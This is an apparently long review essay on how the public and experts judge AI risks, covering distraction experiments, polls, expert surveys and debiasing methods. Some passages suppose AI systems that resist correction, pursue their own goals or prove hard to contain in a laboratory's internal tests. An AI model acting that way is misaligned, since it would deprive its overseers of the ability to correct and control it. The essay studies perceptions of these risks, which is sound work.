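In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

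Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI escaping human control or otherwise threatening humanity. Others read five about immediate harms, such as biased decisions, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

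Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The measures were *capability* (how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it), *likelihood* (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). In the June study, which used all three measures, participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. Even participants who had just read about catastrophe rated immediate harms higher than existential ones.

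The table shows how much reading the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading no headlines. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash means the article gives no such result.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
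| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would be significant at the usual five per cent level.

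The headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest, an average increase of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It is also hard to interpret, because the capability question asks about two things at once, and Hoes and Gilardi suspected that it mixed likelihood with impact. The increase isn't necessarily a distortion, since a headline reporting that leading scientists fear a catastrophe gives readers who didn't know this some reason to fear one too.

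Only the May study showed any sign of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. They also rated immediate harms as more likely, which is the opposite of distraction, but that difference could easily have been chance. Neither effect appeared in June, when the sample was larger. The drop in May may have been chance, or reading about extinction may have made biased software look small by comparison, which would be a change of perspective more than a loss of concern.

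The strangest result is that participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks as similarly significant, though hardly anyone would say on reflection that human extinction matters about as much as biased software. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates misinformation an eight can rate extinction only two points higher. But the result also fits the experiments in which dread levelled off at around 100 deaths, and it suggests that people may care too little about AI takeover.

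### Is worry a finite pool?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry is one psychological reason to believe it. For example, a mother who has just learned that her son is ill may stop worrying about the rent, even though it is no easier to pay.

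The experiments are evidence against a simple version of this idea, in which worries about AI compete mainly with one another. The February result suggests the opposite, since reading about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps the headlines made people feel worse about AI in general, and this raised their estimates of all its risks, as the affect heuristic would predict.

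The experiments do not rule out a looser version of the idea, in which the pool of worry is strictly fixed but also covers matters unrelated to AI. Suppose the headlines add 0.28 points of worry about catastrophe, and the loss is spread evenly over ten other worries, including war, illness and money. Each would fall by only 0.028 points, which is too little for the experiments to have detected, since in June even a shift of 0.12 points was hard to tell from chance. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important other social issues were, but in their article they test the distraction hypothesis only with ratings of what AI itself might do.

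Those ratings also measure worry only indirectly, because they record people's beliefs about what AI can do, how likely an outcome is and how much it would matter. Someone can still believe that AI will eliminate many jobs while thinking about it much less than before. To find out whether that person's worry had changed, a researcher might ask what had been on their mind that week, or give them $100 to divide between charities.

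Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for a year. Any crowding out might build up slowly as people lose patience with the subject, or the effect on fear of catastrophe might fade by the next morning. Many participants had probably seen similar warnings by 2024, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, not of all the publicity since 2023.

### Why institutions might still be distracted

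Even if worrying more about one AI risk doesn't make people worry less about others, institutions have limited money and time to divide among them. For example, a parliamentary committee might have ten days for hearings on AI. If a frightening report made voters more worried about AI takeover and no less worried about surveillance, the chair might give seven of those days to takeover. Surveillance would then get less time, but a survey of voters' worries would not detect this effect.

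Critics who call existential risk a distraction are usually talking about companies and governments. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct their reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The critics argue that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. They conclude that this leaves less effort for addressing today's harms.

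Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of these steps. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the surge of investment better than warnings about extinction do. Executives also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played down risks. California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became more prominent, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving money.

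These examples show that governments did not forget about present harms, but not what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Perhaps they would have done more about those harms. The critics can't observe that either, so their evidence has the same problem. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover, so a regulator with money for only one project has to choose. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the team is not neutral in this dispute.

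### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation. In October 2025, the foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling.

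This method makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message very important. Messages about jobs ranked first on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can go, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these processes affects reactions to AI in particular.

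Avoiding thoughts of death can't be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. The strong results for messages about children are also hard to explain this way. In focus groups, people kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news of Raine's death broke in August 2025. So did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero through years of warnings about extinction. People seem to pay attention to death when the victim is a specific person with a family.

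Personal relevance explains more, but it does not easily explain worry about jobs. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade. Yet Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that only 27 per cent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Many people who expect AI to destroy jobs apparently do not expect to lose their own, and the two beliefs are compatible, since most workers could keep their jobs even if many others lost theirs.

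The message test has other weaknesses. It used only three messages per theme, so one clumsy message can greatly lower a theme's average. This is roughly what happened to mental health, because of a message about a chatbot therapist. The test also measured what would persuade people to sign a petition or contact a politician, not what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because they hope the resulting rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, would also help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that the campaign might instead end with age limits on chatbots.

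### How the question changes the ranking

Fear of losing control of AI came last when people had to choose between themes, but it looks much stronger when pollsters ask about dangers one at a time. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in various polls around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about it. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, about as many people were concerned about AI's effects on jobs (57 per cent) and on relationships (60 per cent).

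The newest American polls show the same thing. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of adults said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These similar ratings give little indication of which goal people would put first. "Human control" is also vague, since respondents may have been thinking of anything from preventing a machine uprising to having a doctor check a computer's diagnosis.

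One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, saying that people relate to it. A pollster who asked for his biggest worry would have recorded jobs, but one who asked whether he was concerned about robots might well have recorded that concern instead.

Stronger wording doesn't necessarily lower the numbers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This is compatible with the low likelihood ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, since concern is not an estimate of probability. People may also have been thinking of a longer period than ten years. But Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at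 Quinnipiac. If an instinct for detecting enemies is influencing these answers, it seems to respond more to a person using AI than to the AI itself. We would expect this from the experiments in which people resented unfair offers from a human player but not from a computer.

The answers a poll offers can change which risk ranks first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll from early 2026 that offered two answers about the electricity used by data centres. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29 per cent, blackouts for 24 per cent and job loss for 21 per cent. Without the two electricity answers, the 53 per cent who chose them would have had to pick something else, and job loss might easily have ranked first. Similarly, a researcher could make AI takeover look like a leading fear by splitting the other risks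 into many small items, or a trivial one by merging them into a few large ones.

Whether concern about AI is growing depends on the survey question. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the spread of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who are more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and the table in Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, shows that it has barely changed since. The rise came soon after the release of ChatGPT and during the first wave of extinction warnings, so the timing doesn't show which of them alarmed people. Yet Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in one year, and YouGov also reports rising concern in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*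 (2026).

According to Pew's figures, fear of AI job losses has grown more steadily than general concern about AI. In June 2026, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a survey of 37 countries that also found pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality.

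Political differences also depend on how the question is worded. YouGov found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious, while Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise human control. An instinct that everyone shares could explain the agreement but not the gap, which probably has more to do with trust in business and government.

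### Calm, neglect and visible victims

The surveys suggest that the public is not overwhelmed by fear of an AI takeover. Most people express concern when asked, but they rate a catastrophe as less likely than more familiar harms, and warnings about it affect them less than warnings about jobs or children.

This ranking could be sound judgment. AI already produces misinformation and biased decisions, whereas no AI system has seized control from humans, and Hoes and Gilardi's likelihood question covered only the next ten years. A well-informed person who gave takeover a five per cent chance in that period would also rate it less likely than misinformation, even though a five per cent chance would be alarming.

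The low rating for takeover could equally reflect neglect. The people on flood plains who prepared only for floods they remembered would also have ranked a record flood below a leaking roof. Someone who has never thought about how an AI system might get around its engineers will rate takeover low, and so will someone who has studied the arguments for a year and found them weak. A rating from one to ten can't distinguish between them. Changing something relevant to the risk, as in the test described at the start, might tell them apart.

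Lost jobs have visible victims, so people's strong concern about them may not show that they notice structural harm. The harms to children that did so well in Seismic's test also have visible victims, and are often not structural. Inequality is closer to a harm with no particular victim or culprit, and messages about it were among those that people tended to pick as least compelling. None of these polls asked whether voters might slowly lose their influence over governments that no longer need them. A poll could therefore show that the public is very worried about AI and society without measuring concern about that danger.

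The best evidence that people do notice slow, diffuse harm comes from an open-ended Pew question, which asked Americans who saw high risks in AI to name the main ones. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the answers with the podcast host Wiblin in September 2025. The most common answer, given by 27 per cent, was that AI would erode human abilities and social connections. The next most common was loss of control, which included laws arriving too late as well as machines getting out of hand. A notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* without prompting.

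Gilbert's theory would not predict that answer to come first, because the erosion of human abilities is gradual and nobody intends it. It may rank first partly because people can picture it happening to someone they know. One teacher wrote about pupils who might never develop curiosity or learn to think through a problem, because a machine would spare them the struggle. She was describing a slow change in a whole society, but she pictured it in the children she taught.

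## Whether experts judge AI risk differently

People who call public fears exaggerated usually mean that experts are less afraid. That is a good reason to doubt the public if expertise protects against the distortions that affect everyone else. Research on older hazards suggests that it protects against some errors but not others. AI experts also disagree so much that the comparison depends heavily on which experts are asked.

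### Experts on older hazards

Slovic made the classic case for expertise in *Perception of risk*. Experts' ratings of a technology's risk corresponded closely to the number of people it killed each year, while lay people's ratings depended more on qualities such as dread. But in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe point out that only one earlier study had tested whether experts judge the size of such risks more accurately than lay people. That study used a mixed group of 15 experts.

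Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts' risk judgments with the public's. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones compared groups that also differed socially and demographically. If most of the experts are men, for instance, and men tend to rate risks lower than women do, researchers can mistake the effect of gender for that of expertise.

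Experts who are accurate about one hazard may be inaccurate about another. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often give poor probabilities when they lack background data or never find out how their earlier judgments turned out. A life insurer learns every year how many customers have died, but nobody who estimates the chance of an AI takeover gets such feedback. Expertise should therefore improve judgments of takeover less than judgments of present structural harms, which have more measurable effects.

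### Toxicologists and their employers

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic compared 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology with 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. The two groups differed most on dose. Toxicologists know that almost anything is poisonous in a large enough amount, but the public tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer.

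Ignoring the dose is a distortion by the insensitivity test described at the start, and the experts mostly avoided it. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reported a survey of 312 British toxicologists, 91 per cent of whom rejected the idea that a person exposed to a carcinogen would probably get cancer. Even so, 28 per cent said they would not drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen at levels too low to concern regulators. They might have kept some of the lay intuition, or they might have thought bottled water was a cheap precaution.

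Expertise did less to remove an employer's influence. Neil and colleagues found that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. The industry scientists were also somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on humans, but less confident when a test suggested that a chemical caused cancer.

There are good reasons to be cautious about such tests. Most of the British toxicologists thought that animal studies exaggerate cancer risk because the animals receive far larger doses than people do. But university scientists know this too, so it does not explain why industry scientists were more sceptical. The industry scientists may have wanted their employers' products to be safe, or people who already trusted chemicals may have been more willing to work for the companies that make them. The split has lasted,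 and industry scientists in a recent survey of 166 experts were more doubtful than others about testing how chemicals affect behaviour, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Scientists agree chemicals can affect behaviour*.

Other personal differences also mattered. For 27 of 29 hazards, female toxicologists in Britain were more likely than male ones to rate the risk as moderate or high. Slovic and colleagues also mention a Canadian survey in which toxicologists' technical judgments correlated with their gender and general outlook on society. The British toxicologists disagreed considerably about how toxic chemicals were even when they read the same summaries of animal studies. Their training had taught them to consider the dose but had not given them a common way to interpret ambiguous evidence, and nearly all the evidence about AI takeover is ambiguous.

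### Experts and the public on the same futures

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts about the 71 possible developments from their German survey. Each participant rated 15 of the developments. The table gives the experts' and the public's average answers on whether a development would happen within ten years, on a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

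| In ten years, AI… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| is influenced by an elite | +52 | +28 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | +71 | +55 |
| Average of all 71 developments | +25 | +13 |

The experts thought takeover was much less likely than the public did, but they thought these structural harms were more likely. We would expect this pattern if evolved intuitions made lay people overestimate takeover and overlook structural harm, and if expertise corrected both errors.

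Guessing may explain part of the pattern. The public's ratings were closer together than the experts', perhaps because many people were guessing, which tends to raise ratings for unlikely developments and lower them for likely ones. But guessing can't fully explain the ratings for loss of control. The public rated it slightly more likely than the average development, whereas the experts rated it 49 points below their average.

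The groups also differed in the ways Rowe and Wright warned about. Men made up 78 per cent of the experts and 48 per cent of the public sample, and the median expert was about 15 years younger than the median member of the public. Gender may matter a good deal. In the Pew surveys that Yam discussed with Wiblin, 63 per cent of male AI experts expected a positive future from AI, compared with 36 per cent of female experts.

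Brauner and colleagues also examined how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits. In predicting how positively a person valued AI, perceived risk had about half the weight of perceived benefit among the public, and about a third among experts. When the researchers compared the 71 developments instead of people, risk had almost the same weight in both groups, so experts disliked a risky development about as much as the public did. The lower weight among experts in the first comparison therefore may not mean that they are complacent about danger.

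Experts and the public differed more clearly in how strongly individuals' judgments of risk and benefit were related. Members of the public who saw large risks in AI tended to see small benefits, with a correlation of −0.64. The link was weaker among experts, at −0.30. People who judge risks and benefits by whether they like AI in general, which is known as the affect heuristic, would show such a link, so experts may rely less on this heuristic.

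Experts can be less concerned than the public about job losses from AI without thinking them less likely. According to Wiblin, 56 per cent of the American public but only 25 per cent of AI experts were highly concerned about AI leading to job losses. Yet in the study by Brauner and colleagues, experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs. They rated that prospect as roughly neutral, while the public rated it as clearly bad.

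The experts may have been calm because they also thought AI would create jobs, which the public doubted. They may also have been thinking of their own prospects. In the Pew surveys, 76 per cent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. A translator about to lose her work and an engineer whose salary is rising could agree on every forecast and still differ in how much the forecasts worry them.

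### Loss of control among 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI risks by experts. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

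Each expert chose up to three of 24 risks as top concerns for the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). The item closest to agentic takeover, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", was outside the top five both as a concern and by average severity.

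That ranking understates how seriously the experts took it. They also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, either if governments and companies carried on as usual or if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Carrying on as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
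| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

False information was among the top five risks by average severity, though the experts gave it only a 13 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. AI pursuing its own goals had a lower average severity but a higher chance of catastrophe. The experts apparently thought AI pursuing its own goals was more likely than false information to do either very little harm or an enormous amount, which an average doesn't show.

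The list also split takeover between several items. "Dangerous capabilities" included deception and self-proliferation, so an expert who feared that a system would copy itself and escape could have chosen either that item or the one about AI's own goals. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars. The 17 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of takeover.

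Power centralisation came second among the experts' concerns, although it is a structural harm that can occur without a villain or a sudden event. One expert wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse by technical means. This is some evidence that experts notice the slow harms that Gilbert expected people to neglect.

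The results for overreliance are harder to interpret. It ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. The two rankings come from different groups, because all the experts chose top concerns but each rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found some risks outside their own field especially salient, or cared about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture. If salience is the explanation, it raised concern about a gradual harm with no culprit, which is the opposite of what Gilbert would predict.

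The severity scale may be a bigger cause. It covered ten kinds of damage, including deaths, financial losses and breaches of privacy, but had no category for people losing skills or friendships. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found security disasters easier to imagine at the upper levels of the scale than gradual social changes. If so, the availability heuristic influenced the experts' ratings and made structural harm look less severe than it is.

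The absolute numbers deserve even more caution than the rankings. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion, because the catastrophes probably overlap and the researchers never asked for a combined estimate. Asking about 24 risks one by one may also have inflated the estimates through the unpacking effect. Most participants had chosen to answer a survey about AI risk and rated the areas in which they specialised, so they may well worry more than other experts do.

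### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Experts who dismiss AI takeover may have studied the arguments and rejected them, or they may never have encountered them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which by emailing a survey to 1,090 people who worked in or studied machine learning, 111 of whom responded.

Although instrumental convergence is central to the case for expecting a takeover, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity explained about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

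Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The weak correlation does not establish that, since people who were already worried had more reason to read about the subject. People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

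Most respondents (77 per cent) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still warrant concern.

Respondents' answers varied most with the kind of work they did. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while academics averaged 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. But only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their close agreement may reflect the views of one small community.

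The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings and asked for their opinions before and after. The readings were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

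Concern rose slightly overall, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect, and the vivid scenario raised concern no more than the others. This might mean experts resist a gripping story better than the public does, but only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found when thousands of people read headlines about catastrophe. Many of the experts had probably also settled their views long before the experiment.

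### Why insiders might be too calm

People who worry about AI takeover point to several biases that could make developers underestimate the risk. One is the *illusion of control*, the expectation of succeeding more often than the odds justify. The psychologist Ellen Langer described it in 1975, and dozens of experiments followed. An engineer who has fixed every fault in her systems so far may feel sure she can fix the next one, even if the next system can resist correction.

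Familiarity could add to a developer's confidence in a system. In the *mere-exposure effect*, people come to like something more because they encounter it often. Liking the system could then make it seem safer through the *affect heuristic*, the tendency to judge risks by how one feels about their source. *Optimism bias* is the tendency of people to think they are less at risk than their peers, so a developer might accept that AI is dangerous but believe that the danger comes from a rival's careless model. Through *escalation of commitment*, a team that has spent two years on a design may keep going after finding a serious flaw, because abandoning the design would mean admitting that the time was wasted.

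These biases are well documented in other settings, but their effect on AI developers' estimates of takeover has only been inferred. They should affect judgments of takeover more than judgments of structural harm, because an engineer can easily overestimate her control over her own system but is unlikely to think she controls the labour market. The experts surveyed by Brauner and colleagues rated loss of control as unlikely and structural harms as likely, a pattern that either expert knowledge or an illusion of control would produce.

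Money could have a similar effect. Many people at AI companies own shares that would lose value if governments halted development. Like the toxicologists, they could be biased without being dishonest. A researcher could test for this bias by giving company staff and outside specialists reports of a safety test that were identical except for the result. Half of each group would read that the model passed and half that it failed, and everyone would rate how reliable the test was. Company staff would show the asymmetry that Neil and colleagues found among industry toxicologists if they trusted the test when the model passed and found fault with it when the model failed, while the outsiders treated both results alike.

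### Why insiders might be too worried

Safety researchers have interests too, because their salaries, grants and reputations depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously. Self-selection is probably a larger problem, because people who think a takeover is likely have the most reason to spend their careers trying to prevent one.

Suppose that among 1,000 computer scientists, 100 put the chance of AI takeover at 30 per cent and the other 900 put it at 2 per cent. Half of the more worried group go into safety research, and so do nine of the others. These 59 safety researchers give an average estimate of about 26 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent among all 1,000 scientists. A poll of safety researchers would therefore show high estimates even if their work had taught them nothing about the risk.

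Agreement among worried AI safety scientists is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. These scientists may still be right, and may have chosen the field because they had thought about the problem more carefully. Agreement among people who join a company to build more capable AI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those who think such work is reckless are less likely to apply. To separate the effect of selection from what people learn in the job, researchers could ask them for risk estimates before they enter either field and again a few years later.

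### If laboratory staff raised the alarm

All these surveys came before the most capable models of 2026, some of which only laboratory staff can examine. Suppose an AI company's strongest unreleased models prove hard to contain in internal tests, and many employees come to believe the models are too dangerous to release.

The employees may be worried because they have watched what the models do and know more than anyone else. Many of them would lose money if their employer delayed a release, so their warning carries more weight than the same warning from someone with nothing to lose. If they also have an illusion of control over the models, it would take strong evidence to overcome it.

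Alternatively, worried people may have frightened one another. Many of the company's employees may have joined because they already feared advanced AI, and news of a few dramatic test results could spread quickly among them and become the examples everyone thinks of first. Outsiders might also overestimate how common the alarm is if reporters speak mainly to staff willing to discuss their fears and hear little from colleagues who have none.

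The company could test the two readings by surveying its employees. If the alarm comes from what the models do, employees who have tested them should be more worried than colleagues with similar backgrounds and similar earlier views who have not. If it comes from selection and shared stories, access to the models should make little difference. The company could also let outside specialists examine the records of the containment tests. Those records would be evidence about the models' behaviour regardless of how frightened the staff were.

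## Methods for correcting one person's judgment

An engineer at an AI company may wonder whether she is too frightened of her employer's models or too used to them. She can't check her estimate of the chance of an AI takeover against the outcome, but she can change how she reaches it. Psychologists and risk analysts have tried many methods of *debiasing*, procedures meant to reduce systematic error in judgment, on questions with known answers, and some help a good deal. Hardly anyone has tested them on estimates of AI risk, so their value there must mostly be inferred from results on quizzes, mock trials and business decisions.

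### Which biases people can correct

In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) sorted about two dozen biases by how hard they are to correct when an analyst asks someone for a judgment. The biases that are easy to correct come from using a poor method. For example, few people still say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller once someone shows them the logic. Many of the biases that are hard to correct come from automatic associations, which persist even when a person understands what is wrong with them. Biases that come from wanting or fearing an outcome are all hard to correct. The table lists the biases that matter most for AI.

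| Bias | Correction | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Easy | Estimate one event, then the other assuming the first has happened |
| Neglect of base rates | Easy | Estimate the base rate separately from the evidence about the case |
| Availability | Hard | Statistics, counterexamples, training in probability |
| Anchoring on an initial number | Hard | Avoid the number, or supply several different ones |
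| Overconfidence | Hard | Start with the extremes and imagine how even they could be wrong |
| Omitting important possibilities | Hard | Prompt for more, and ask for unusual scenarios |
| Judging by feeling | Hard | Neutral descriptions, and people with different views |
| Wishful thinking | Hard | Imaginary bets against the hoped-for outcome |

The review lists availability among the biases that are hard to correct, along with judging by feeling, which is the closest item on that list to dread. It does not cover agency detection, so it does not show whether people can learn to correct that. Even when an error is easy to correct, someone must first notice it, and a person working alone may not.

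### Warnings, opposites and training

The easiest method is to tell people about a bias and ask them to avoid it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski in which participants judged whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that could become blocked and cause a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent, as did 56 per cent of a third group who also learned of the flood but were explicitly told to avoid hindsight.

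Warnings do little against anchoring. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. In later studies, telling people to ignore the first number reduced such effects slightly or not at all, and people usually denied that the number had influenced them. Readers told that *The Terminator* may have affected their estimates of AI risk will probably conclude that it affected only other people's.

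A warning about a bias can also change the wrong judgment. When Small and colleagues taught people about the identifiable victim effect, the lesson mainly reduced donations to an identified girl. Similarly, telling people that AI takeover stories are vivid might make them worry less about takeover without making them worry more about surveillance.

More specific instructions work better. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. They asked some of them to consider, for each study, whether they would have judged its methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This did more to stop people from accepting studies they agreed with and finding fault with the others than a plain request to be fair and unbiased. Considering the opposite also helps with anchoring, according to Montibeller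 and von Winterfeldt, who cite experiments in which people's estimates moved further from an initial number after they thought of reasons against it.

When the engineer reads that a model has passed a containment test, she could use this method by asking what she would think of the same test if the model had failed. The method should help her less with the overall question of takeover, because it requires her to know the opposite case. If she has read only one side, she may think of two weak objections, dismiss both and feel surer than before.

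Training takes longer but can reduce several biases at once. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that people showed less bias after a single session with an instructional video or a computer game, and that the improvement was still there when they tested people again months later. The games, which gave players feedback on their own mistakes, generally worked better than the videos.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge ran a field test to check whether people had merely learned to do well on bias tests. Business students played the game either before or after solving a case for a course, without knowing that the two were connected. The case disguised the *Challenger* launch as a decision about whether to enter a car race. Students who had played the game first were less likely to choose to race, the tempting but worse option.

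That is encouraging, because real decisions are seldom labelled as tests of bias. But the case had a better answer that students could find by looking for evidence against their first idea. Nobody has shown that such training improves judgments of AI takeover, and it mainly targeted biases such as confirmation bias and anchoring rather than dread.

### Practising with feedback

Someone is *well calibrated* if things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. To measure this, researchers can ask people a factual question, such as how many eggs the United States produces in a year, and have them give a range they are 98 per cent sure contains the answer. If people are well calibrated, only 20 in 1,000 answers should fall outside their ranges. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in which 426 in 1,000 fell outside.

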